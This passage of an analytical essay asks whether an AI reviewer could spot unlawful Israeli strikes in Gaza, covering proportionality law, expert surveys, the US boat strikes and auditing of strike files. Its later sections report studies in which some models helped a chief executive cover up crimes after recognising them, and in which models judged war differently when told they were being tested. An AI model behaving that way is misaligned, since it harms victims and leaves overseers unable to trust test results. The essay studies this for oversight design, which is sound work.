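A civilian-harm threshold, unlike the curfew order, concerns civilian deaths foreseen in attacks on military targets. The order told police to shoot civilians, and no further fact about the villagers' journey home could have made that lawful. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that when armies kill civilians intentionally, "everyone knows that's murder", but that matters are less clear when they attack a military target and foresee civilian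 deaths. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* makes the same distinction in legal terms, stating that the rule of proportionality covers only incidental harm from an attack directed against a military objective.

The wording "up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative" therefore does not settle whether the rule is manifestly unlawful. If the figure only sets who may approve a strike, as the military says, the rule is not illegal on its face. If it lets officers skip the assessment of each strike, the rule conflicts with the law, but a soldier would have to know that officers were using it that way to recognize the conflict.

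The Kafr Qasim case also can't show that a reviewer needs to see the rule, because each shooting was as plainly illegal as the order behind it. A reviewer who knew only that police had shot an unarmed woman on her way home would have objected.

### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, has its own rule on obedience. Israel is not a party, but the court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine joined in 2015. Under Article 33, subordinates accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if they had a legal duty to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

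The condition about knowledge could make a reviewer's objection matter even when the illegality was not manifest. An officer who had read an explanation of why a strike was unlawful would find it harder to claim ignorance. He could still say he had honestly disagreed, and he would soon have grounds to say so if the reviewer objected to every file.

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is "excessive". Article 8 of the Rome Statute, however, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. An attack can therefore break the law without being a crime that the International Criminal Court could punish.

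A reviewer applying the Protocol would have to judge every strike, including those on which reasonable lawyers would differ. A reviewer applying the statute would object only to strikes that were hard to defend, so it would make fewer mistaken objections but approve more unlawful strikes. Reviewing strikes in advance is meant to prevent violations, so the Protocol's standard fits the task better. The reviewer could also state how confident it was, which would let a commander tell a close case from a flagrant one.

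An AI reviewer's confidence would depend partly on the kind of strike. Gillard (2018) explains in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that the proportionality rule covers both planned attacks and attacks in the heat of battle, but that the information reasonably available and the feasible precautions differ. Troops under fire may have to act on a rough estimate, but planners preparing to bomb a house where a man sleeps every night usually have time to improve theirs, and a reviewer could require them to do so.

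### How many deaths experts would accept

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, gives some idea of how far experts agree on what is excessive. It reports an experiment testing how reliably people apply the rule of proportionality. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

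*Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the scenarios and results in more detail. Participants read about a country fighting off an unjustified invasion. After two weeks of heavy losses, it has a chance to bomb an enemy target. In one scenario the target is the enemy's army headquarters, which has considerable strategic value. In the other it is a relatively small air base, one of three that the enemy uses. Both targets are near densely populated areas, neither can be attacked by a less harmful method, and the opportunity will probably be gone by the next day.

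Participants could allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many it killed, name the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths, or say they could not give a reasoned answer. The table shows the answers of those who named a number.

| Target and group | People who named a number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 |
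| Headquarters, officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 |
| Headquarters, public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 |
| Air base, academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Air base, officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Air base, public | 160 | 40 | 12–100 |

The middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters spanned a tenfold range, and a few enormous answers pulled their average up to 2,027 deaths. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than the others and agreed less with one another. The officers' combat experience and the academics' field of study made little difference. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said of the rate for converting military value into acceptable deaths that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

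The experts did understand the principle. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, whereas the public showed no reliable difference. The experts also chose the extreme answers less often than the public did. But irrelevant details, such as the order of the scenarios, influenced the academics, though the researchers found no such effect among the officers.

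The headquarters figures come from only 66 of the 289 academics, those who were willing to name a number, and they may not be typical of experts generally. Another limitation is that the scenarios were short. In an exchange on Just Security about a similar survey, Blank, Corn and Jensen objected that its scenarios lacked context and asked people to judge the results of attacks instead of what attackers expected. Most real decisions come with more context, which could make experts agree more or less.

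The answers can illustrate the difference between the two legal standards. For the air base, a reviewer that objected whenever most of these officers would have objected would do so when a strike was expected to kill more than 50 people. If it waited until three quarters of them would have objected, the threshold would be 100. The first reviewer would therefore object to a strike expected to kill 70 people, and the second would not. Officers' opinions do not decide what the law means, but the gap shows how much could depend on the word "clearly".

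No scenario in the experiment involved a junior fighter, so it can't establish what experts would think of the reported figure of 20, but it does allow a rough comparison. A quarter of the academics who named a number would have accepted no more than 15 deaths to destroy a working air base, and the median officer would have accepted 50. If acceptable deaths rose in proportion to military value, that officer could accept 20 for a junior fighter only if killing him was worth at least two fifths as much as destroying the base. People's answers aren't that proportional, and the officers' median was 50 for both targets. Even so, experts would probably object to 20 deaths much more often for one junior fighter than for an air base.

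Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan conclude that experts reliably recognize extreme cases. They suggest that the drafters of the treaty may have had only such cases in mind when they prohibited "excessive" harm. The experiment supports this less directly than they suggest, because neither of its scenarios involved a trivial target. If a strike on a sleeping private is an extreme case, a reviewer could recognize that it is illegal even though experts disagree about headquarters and air bases.

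Two Israeli legal scholars, responding in the same report, suggested ways around the disagreement. Mordechai Kremnitzer proposed asking how many deaths among one's own civilians one would accept if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. A reviewer could ask whether an enemy would be justified in destroying a house with 20 Israeli civilians inside to kill one Israeli private home on leave. Few Israeli officers would say yes, though loyalty might influence their answer as much as law. Amichai Cohen would focus instead on the precautions a commander takes before a strike and the inquiry afterwards. He notes that in the few international convictions for breaching proportionality, the attackers had also neglected precautions, and that no court had convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

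No replication appears to have been published. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. In a related study of how people judge collateral harm to anonymous bystanders, Danielson et al. (2024) point out that people who see war as a struggle between whole nations may find enemy civilian deaths acceptable or even desirable. So agreement among officers during a war would not prove that a figure was lawful.

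### Whether a weak identification standard is easier to recognize

It is easier to judge whether a man was attacked only because a database listed him than to weigh 20 deaths against his military importance. A reviewer would only have to check whether the file contained any other evidence that he was a fighter. If staff could feasibly have verified his status and didn't, they breached the duty to verify, however many people the strike was expected to kill. The objection would not depend on a disputed reading of the law, since the military says its own procedures forbid relying on a listing alone.

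However, the illegality would not necessarily have been manifest to a soldier. An officer who hears that the system is right nine times out of ten and that the army has approved its use may believe that an official list gives him reasonable grounds. He would also be looking at a name on a screen, whereas the police at Kafr Qasim could see whom they were shooting.

The reported practice of checking only that the target was male is easier to recognize as inadequate. An instruction to check nothing else, even when staff had hours to do so, would come closer to manifest illegality than the figure of 20.

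Every file has to include the civilian-harm estimate, but a reviewer would still need to see the evidence behind the label "fighter". With that evidence, an AI reviewer would probably object to the identification standard more often, and more confidently, than to the threshold.

### Strikes on suspected drug boats

In 2025, American forces faced objections both to their campaign against suspected drug boats and to their decision to strike one boat a second time. They first attacked that boat in the Caribbean on 2 September. About 41 minutes later, a second strike killed two survivors who had been trying to right part of the wreck. By early December, the campaign had killed at least 87 people in 22 strikes, according to *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025).

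The Trump administration justified the campaign by declaring that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Anderson and Orpett reject this and consider the strikes almost certainly unlawful. Just Security's *The Many Ways in Which the September 2 Caribbean Strike was Unlawful*, written before the second strike became public, argues that the operation was manifestly unlawful. It claims that in any other administration, virtually any government lawyer would have dismissed the idea at once. American military guidance calls an order "manifestly illegal" if a reasonable person would recognize it as wrong, even allowing for the duty to obey.

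The personnel involved carried out the strike anyway. The most likely explanation, according to Just Security, is that they accepted the president's claim of an armed conflict and so treated alleged gang membership as enough to make someone a target. Anderson and Orpett add that a classified legal opinion reportedly supported the campaign. Such opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, so service members could feel obliged to act on one even if they did not find it credible.

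People could object to the second strike without rejecting the whole campaign. The law protects shipwrecked people, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. Leaders of both parties on the armed services committees promised to investigate. The campaign as a whole had killed many more people, but the second strike closely matched a prohibition that officers learn in training.

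That match did not prevent the strike. The commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, said military lawyers had confirmed he could lawfully order it. He reportedly argued that the survivors might have reached safety and gone back to trafficking. Anderson and Orpett point out that trying to save a boat could count as a hostile act only if drug smuggling was itself an armed attack. The administration used that argument to justify the whole campaign, and it helped to excuse a strike that a specific rule prohibited.

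The comparison with Gaza is imperfect, because the fighting there is undoubtedly an armed conflict and the law allows attacks on members of Hamas's armed wing. But the reported figure of 20 resembles the campaign's legal authority in that senior officials had set it, so people below them could treat the question as closed. A reviewer would be more likely to object to a strike file containing a fact that clearly triggered a specific rule, such as a record showing that the target was a paramedic, than to one containing the number 18, which does not trigger any such rule by itself.

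### What insiders noticed at the time

It is hard to establish what Israeli personnel recognized during the war because most who have spoken did so afterwards. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, an NPR review of the film, says some of the 24 interviewees express guilt and regret, while others see themselves as cogs in a necessary war machine. Asked whether Israel is committing genocide, one answers, "Yes. Completely." He may not have held that view when he helped to prepare strikes.

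The interviewees are clearer about the facts they knew. Another soldier describes using a 12-year-old girl's phone to confirm that her father was at home, and says, "You hack her phone and then you kill her." He evidently knew that the child would be in the house. Under the Rome Statute, such knowledge matters in deciding whether an attacker knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, but it doesn't show that the soldier thought the strike was illegal.

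Other insiders drew different conclusions from similar facts. A. objected to the number of civilian deaths, B. trusted the statistics, and one of Schwarz's interviewees took the target's approval as moral cover. These mixed reactions are weak evidence of a black flag, although the men who fired at Kafr Qasim had not seen one either.

The division of labour may explain part of the difference. The police at Kafr Qasim could see the people in front of them and knew what they had been ordered to do. In Gaza, one person might check a voice recording, another calculate the civilian-harm estimate and a third choose the bomb. None of them necessarily knew that a strike combined weak identification with a high expected death toll. An AI reviewer reading the whole file could notice that combination, so its task might be easier than each soldier's.

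### Evidence that would settle the point

The text of the October 2023 orders would show whether commanders had to assess each strike or were allowed to skip the assessment. A written instruction to skip it would openly contradict the law, and any competent reviewer who read the order could object. The legal advice the general staff received when it issued the orders would matter almost as much. If military lawyers warned then that 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative would normally be excessive, it would be hard to argue later that nobody could have known this.

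Records of refusals would show whether people recognized a problem at the time. Investigators would need to know how many Israeli officers and lawyers received the rules, how many objected, and whether they objected on legal grounds or for other reasons, such as saving munitions. Silence would be hard to interpret, since soldiers may keep quiet out of fear or because they saw only part of the process.

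Researchers could test the missing case by giving officers and lawyers from several countries the same file on a junior operative asleep at home and varying only the expected civilian deaths, say one, five, ten or 20. They could ask each participant whether the harm was excessive and whether it was clearly excessive. A second set of files could keep the deaths constant and vary the evidence that the man was a fighter, from a listing alone to an intercepted order to his squad. If nine in ten participants called 20 deaths clearly excessive, a reviewer that approved such a strike would be failing at something most professionals can do. If they split evenly, the reviewer could still object, but it would have to present its objection as a judgement on a disputed question.

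## Whether a language model would apply the law against the rule it is given

Suppose a strike file is accurate and most lawyers would call the expected deaths excessive. An AI reviewer would probably be a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, working from written instructions. If the instructions or the file contained an official rule permitting the strike, the model might apply the rule without considering the law. No published experiment appears to test this directly. The closest studies test how models choose targets and how they respond to people in authority.

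### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

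| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use strike a fixed number of expected civilian deaths based on past cases, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The strikes the models chose averaged 16.5 expected civilian deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five.

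Six countries each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, a total of 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in 73 actions. That is still far too often for a military planner. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, but some of those could be lawful.

The models were playing governments at war, and nobody asked them whether a strike was legal. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged aggression. Only the model and the region changed between simulations, so the results can't show how a standing rule would have affected the models' choices. All three models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently.

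In an earlier study that Drinkall describes, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. That is closer to a reviewer's task, but an openly unlawful order may be easier for a model to recognize than an unlawful strike that an official rule permits. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 models on American military doctrine, including both the law of war and the rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force. It treats both as standards a model should meet, so its results are little help in predicting what a model would do if the two conflicted.

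### How models respond to authority

Some models follow an instruction even after recognizing that it is illegal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a company's chief executive tells AI agents to help cover up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 complied every time and DeepSeek v3.2 nine times. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro complied eight and nine times respectively, after reasoning explicitly about the crimes they were covering up. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

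The Gemini result matters most for an AI reviewer because it shows that knowing the law may not be enough for a model to apply it. But those agents were carrying out an employer's instructions. A model assigned to give a legal opinion has less reason to suppress one, unless it is also told to treat the standing rule as final. Models may also defer to rules simply because they are rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

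*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), a study of small models in criminal legal work, found an effect in the opposite direction. It kept each request the same and changed only an introduction saying that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Three of the four models refused more often, though one would expect such an introduction to make them refuse less. On sexual material, Apertus went from 4 refusals out of 200 to 34 when the introduction said the request came from a lawyer. Qwen 3 rarely refused anything, whatever the introduction said.

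A later version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), reworded the introductions and still found far more refusals than with no introduction. It attributes the effect to the claim of authority itself. But the new introductions matched the old ones in length and style, so any long, formal introduction might have had the same effect. An experiment on strike files would need a neutral note of similar length to rule that out.

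Refusals are also a poor measure of legal judgement. A commander can learn from an objection what is wrong with a strike, but gets no advice from a model that declines to read the file. The law of war doesn't change with the region, yet *WARBENCH* (2026), a test with 136 military scenarios, found that no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, even though those scenarios were as violent as the ones set in other regions.

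### The laboratories' specifications and law-following AI

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. One of OpenAI's rules forbids the model to engage in illegal activity, so a developer cannot authorize it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares the operator (the business or agency deploying Claude) to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt when the potential harm is greater.

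A military that set up an AI reviewer would have the role of developer or operator. Both documents would give the model grounds to reject an instruction to approve an obviously illegal strike. A civilian-harm threshold is harder to judge, because it could plausibly serve a legitimate purpose, such as determining who may approve a strike. But the possible harm is extreme, which calls for more suspicion under Anthropic's approach. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a model made for a military might have different instructions.

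Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a stricter principle, "law-following AI", in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes it, designers should make advanced AI agents refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would serve the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law while acting for someone else. Otherwise, an employer could profit from a crime by having an employee commit it.

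The principle suits an agent that could launch strikes better than one that reviews them. A reviewer only writes opinions, and writing a mistaken one is not normally a crime. The law of war also places its duties on people. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says that "only human beings are addressees" of it. An AI reviewer could therefore approve unlawful strikes without breaking any law itself. Its designers would also have to give it a duty, like a military lawyer's, to advise the commander accurately about the commander's own obligations.

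*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also points out that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. This matters less for an AI reviewer, because it has to assess what the commander knows and intends rather than its own intent.

### Who decides what "lawful" means

A recent American dispute shows why a promise to allow only lawful uses may not settle the matter. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon would not let a private vendor dictate how it used technology it had acquired, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.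 The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and stopped using its products in defence work.

Two courts reached different results under different statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The majority, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

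The dispute concerned procurement and retaliation, not the legality of any strike. But when a contract allows "all lawful purposes", the military's own lawyers usually decide first which purposes qualify. If they had approved a threshold of 20, the military could complain that a model that kept objecting was withholding a service it had paid for. Thayer (2026), siding with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. In a brief reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials countered that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". A company worried about losing contracts could train its model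 to accept whatever government lawyers had approved.

The complaint about control is much weaker if the reviewer only advises, because the commander can still order the strike. Raising objections is part of what the military asked the reviewer to do. A reviewer that always agreed with the military's lawyers would add little to their work.

The reviewer shouldn't ignore those lawyers either, but how much their approval should count depends on what they approved. If the threshold only determines which officer may approve a strike, lawyers could accept it without considering whether 15 deaths would be excessive for a junior operative. In that case, their approval should hardly affect the reviewer's opinion on such a strike. It should count for more if they had examined a disputed question, such as whether Hamas's money changers are lawful targets. Even then, the reviewer would need to know their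 reasons, since a legal opinion reportedly supported the American boat strikes too.

### An experiment with four versions of one file

Researchers could test what a model would do by writing a strike file about a junior member of an armed group who is asleep at home with 15 civilians. The file should include strong evidence of who he is and a reliable count of the people in the house, so that a model could object only to the expected deaths or the choice of time and place. Each model would read the file under four conditions: with no rule, with a threshold of 5 civilian deaths, with a threshold of 20, and with a threshold of 20 marked as approved by counsel. The table gives invented objection rates for three hypothetical models.

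| Version of the file | Model that applies the law | Model that applies the threshold | Model that defers to counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Threshold of 5 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Threshold of 20 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Threshold of 20, approved by counsel | 90% | 20% | 35% |

Researchers should ask separately whether the officer has authority to approve the strike and whether the strike is lawful. With a threshold of 5, a model would be right to say that the decision belongs to a higher command. If researchers counted that answer as a legal objection, a model that only applies the threshold would appear to apply the law more strictly than it does.

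A more precise test would vary the number of civilians expected to die. A strike expected to kill 21 civilians is barely different in law from one expected to kill 20. If the model objected much more often at 21 than at 20, but only when the file contained a threshold of 20, it would be treating the threshold as the legal limit. A small shift in the model's answers on close cases would be easier to defend, because human experts also disagree about those cases and an approved rule might reflect competent legal advice.

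If a model rarely objected even when given no rule, that would suggest weak legal judgement rather than deference. This is a real possibility. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 did worst on multiple-choice-style tasks when they had to detect violations of obligations. Researchers would also need files describing clearly lawful strikes, because otherwise a model that objected to everything would appear to pass.

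About 200 files in each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in objections from 90% to 80%. Writing 200 different files would be better than running one file 200 times, because a model might react to an odd detail in a single file. Four versions of each file would require 800 judgements per model.

A language model could feasibly apply the law even when it conflicts with the rule it is given. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given varying forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the most influence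 on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was added.

A model might therefore object to a strike in an obvious test and approve the same strike in actual use. The files in the experiment should look like ordinary work, and researchers could measure the difference by adding a sentence about testing to some of them. They could also add the text of Article 57 to some files. Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) tried something similar in *EU-Agent-Bench*, giving agents excerpts from European Union law with an instruction to comply. If quoting the law restored objections that the threshold had suppressed, designers would have a simple partial remedy. If it didn't, they could remove the threshold and counsel's approval from the file, though that would not help with a model trained to defer to its operator.

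## Whether reviewing the rules or the pattern of strikes would do better

A model that applied the law perfectly to every file would still review only one strike at a time. If one in ten of the men in the files was not a fighter, the model could not identify which ones, and it might never detect that the share was so high. Someone who read the standing rule, or a thousand files together, would be more likely to notice the problem. It is less clear whether the law would give that person grounds to object, because the rule of proportionality applies to attacks rather than campaigns.

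### What counts as one attack

According to Gillard, at least ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would measure the advantage of an attack "considered as a whole". The United States and Israel have made similar statements without joining the treaty.

Gillard decides where an attack begins and ends by asking whether the advantage of one strike depends on others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little while nearby sites can still fire, so planners should assess the strikes on all of them together. If they count the combined advantage, they must also count the combined civilian harm from those strikes.

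Killing one junior member of Hamas at home does not usually depend on killing another, so by this test each house is a separate attack. A commander could argue that he meant to disable a whole company by bombing 40 of its members in one night, but he would then have to count the civilians in all 40 houses. A reviewer with only one file could not total either the civilians or the military advantage. Existing law can therefore require a reviewer to read several files together.

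### Harm that adds up

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested in its Kupreškić judgment of 2000 that when many attacks each fall in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, their combined harm might make them unlawful. Gillard finds little support for this idea, which could turn a series of lawful attacks into a violation. She thinks repeated high harm instead raises the question of whether the attacker took the precautions that Article 57 requires.

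Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, describe a gap between two bodies of law. The law on going to war mostly concerns the decision to start fighting, and the law on attacks concerns one operation at a time, so neither clearly limits total civilian deaths. After earlier wars in Gaza, Israel answered criticism of the overall death toll by arguing that it could justify the deaths in each operation.

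Lubell and Cohen propose that states adopt a new rule requiring leaders to keep weighing the total harm of a war against its strategic aims. The rule might not always restrain leaders, because it would let them count benefits that don't count for a single attack, such as sparing their own population from bombardment. Experts would probably also struggle to agree about a whole war, since their answers about one headquarters differed tenfold.

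Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025) write about targets that both civilians and fighters use. They argue that existing law requires commanders to consider cumulative harm, which they define as the direct and indirect effects that build up over time from many attacks. They concede that influential states, most notably the United States, disagree.

Some cumulative effects of earlier strikes matter even on the narrowest reading of the law, because they change how much harm the next strike will do. If bombing has driven three families into a house that used to hold one, a strike on it will probably kill about three times as many people. The ordinary proportionality test already counts those deaths, but to anticipate them a reviewer would have to know what had happened in the neighbourhood, and the file on one house may not include that.

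### A thousand proportional strikes

"Death by a thousand proportional strikes", a phrase Lattimer quotes about Mosul and Raqqa, could describe two failures. In one, every strike is proportionate but the total death toll is still terrible. A thousand strikes that each lawfully kill five civilians kill 5,000. In the other, many strikes only look proportionate, because planners keep making the same mistake about who is in the building.

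Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes the first failure. Military lawyers were supposed to assess every coalition strike on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, yet Airwars corroborated evidence of between 8,252 and 13,157 civilian deaths. Andresen sees no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful and blames the law itself, whose drafters assumed civilians and fighters would usually be apart. If he is right, an audit could measure the harm, but reducing it would take stricter law or policy.

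In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) studied the American military's own assessments of civilian casualties and found a pattern of repeated errors, which they attribute to the military learning too little from past ones. The military had explained such cases one at a time. For example, a general told the Senate that the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, was a mistake, and Central Command called any civilian deaths in a 2019 strike accidental. An audit would help most with repeated errors like these, because auditors could look for a shared cause.

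The Israeli order of 8 October 2023 directly limited the cumulative danger to civilians, letting strikes endanger up to 500 a day in total. A limit of 20 for each strike does not limit the daily total. At the early pace of about 430 targets a day, strikes at that limit would have endangered 8,600 people daily, though most strikes endangered far fewer than 20.

The law does not require a daily limit, so removing it two days later was not in itself a breach. But someone had to keep a running total to apply the limit, and that person would have seen how much harm the whole campaign was expected to cause. The IDF did not mention the daily limit in its January 2025 response to the *Times*, so it is unclear whether anyone kept counting after the military dropped it.

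### Reviewing a rule when commanders issue it

The table sets out two alternatives to reviewing strikes one by one. Either could be the work of lawyers, an AI or both.

| | Rule-level review | Pattern audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before a rule takes effect, or within days | At regular intervals while strikes continue |
| What the reviewer needs | The rule, the legal advice on it, and the accuracy of the methods it relies on | A random sample of complete files, the original evidence and later counts of the dead |
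| What the reviewer can detect | Rules that conflict with the law, alone or in combination | High error rates, biased estimates and unwritten habits |
| Who receives the finding | Officers who can change or suspend the rule | The same officers and someone outside their command |

Article 57 also contains a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that this duty includes systemic efforts to reduce harm. On that reading, it could require a military to review its rules even if no single strike had broken the law.

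A reviewer of the rules should consider them together. A lawyer might be able to defend each of the reported rules on identification, home strikes, expected deaths and bombs separately, but together they could let an officer drop an imprecise bomb on the house of a man whose status nobody had checked, with 20 other people inside.

An AI reviewer could test whether the rules allow unlawful strikes by inventing strikes that satisfy every rule and assessing each one under the law. If it could easily invent one that was plainly unlawful, the rules would need another safeguard. The military would reply that its rules never permit a strike and only determine who decides whether to carry one out. The reviewer could then check whether this is written in the rules and taught to officers.

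A long review was hardly possible on 7 October, but an emergency rule could expire after a few days unless lawyers renewed it. The IDF says it kept adjusting its regulations throughout the war, and each change would have been a chance to review them. A reviewer that checked only the rules would still miss anything officers did without a rule, such as the 1,200 names that one officer added on his own initiative.

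### Auditing 1,000 files

Suppose 1,000 strike files list an average of 12 expected civilian deaths each, and 10% of the targets are misidentified, as the reported check of Lavender found. About 100 of the strikes would then target men who are not fighters, even though all 1,000 files describe the target as a fighter. If the misidentified files are otherwise typical, those 100 strikes would account for about 1,200 of the expected civilian deaths. The misidentified men would be civilians too, so the strikes could kill up to 100 more civilians than the files list.

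An auditor could estimate the error rate by rechecking a random 200 of the 1,000 files. This would turn up about 20 errors and put the rate at 10%, give or take about 4 points, so about 60 to 140 of the 1,000 strikes would target the wrong man. The auditor could name the 20 men found in the sample, but not the roughly 80 others in the unchecked files. To protect those others, commanders would have to tighten the identification standard for everyone or suspend strikes that relied on the same evidence.

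An audit's speed matters as much as its precision. At 430 targets a day, about 3,000 more strikes would take place during a week-long audit, including about 300 on the wrong man. A smaller sample could give an earlier warning. If commanders believed that only 2% of targets were misidentified, an auditor who found five errors in 50 files could tell them that a 2% error rate would produce that many errors in only about one in 300 such samples. At an hour per file, five analysts could check the 50 files in a ten-hour day. If approved strikes were delayed until an aircraft was available, the auditor could even sample the files before the attacks.

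A sudden drop in the number of civilian-harm estimates above 20 could be another sign of trouble. If 60 of the 1,000 files gave an estimate of 19 or 20 and only five gave 21 or 22, staff might have adjusted the numbers to keep decisions within their own authority. Or planners might have chosen smaller bombs to stay within the limit, which would benefit civilians. Files above 20 might also have gone to a higher command and been left out of the sample.

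To tell these explanations apart, the auditor would include the higher command's files and check whether the plan changed when the estimate did. The military halved the limit for low-level targets in November 2023, so the auditor could also compare estimates from before and after the change. If they clustered just under 20 before and just under ten after, while the weapons and timing stayed the same, staff were probably fitting their estimates to the rule.

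Comparing estimates with later counts of the dead would test the estimation method. A single strike that kills 30 people when planners expected 12 may be bad luck, but if 100 strikes with an average estimate of 12 killed an average of 20, the method would probably be biased. Even if the averages matched, the neighbourhood phone formula could be wrong for every building, so the auditor would also have to check how far each building's estimate was from the count.

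Airwars and Sky News have already matched some Israeli strikes to their victims, work that Airwars' executive director, Emily Tripp, discussed with Arab News in September 2026. They examined hundreds of videos that the Israeli military had published in the first month of the war, and linked 17 of the strikes to places where Airwars had documented civilian harm. Those strikes reportedly killed more than 400 civilians, an average of about 24 each. They are not typical, because Airwars could match only strikes for which it already had a record of harm. But the military could compare the civilian death toll from each of the 17 strikes with its own estimates.

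American researchers have shown that audits of this kind are possible, at least afterwards. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reports an analysis of thousands of incidents from five countries to find what had led to civilian harm. In one incident, a pilot linked a reported threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Militaries do not always use such findings while the fighting continues. *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (2024), published by the American defence research organization CNA, calls monitoring casualty trends and adjusting operations a lesson "indicated but yet not learned".

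### Secrecy and missing records

Because thresholds are secret, an outside auditor may not know which rule applied on a given day. Basic facts about strikes can be secret too. The American military did not publish detailed times and coordinates for its attacks in Iraq and Syria, which made their proportionality hard to judge, according to The Intercept's *Entire Families Are Being Killed by U.S. Airstrikes in Raqqa, Syria* (2017). An auditor with security clearance could see both the rules and the coordinates. An AI on the military's own network could read thousands of files without giving more people access to them.

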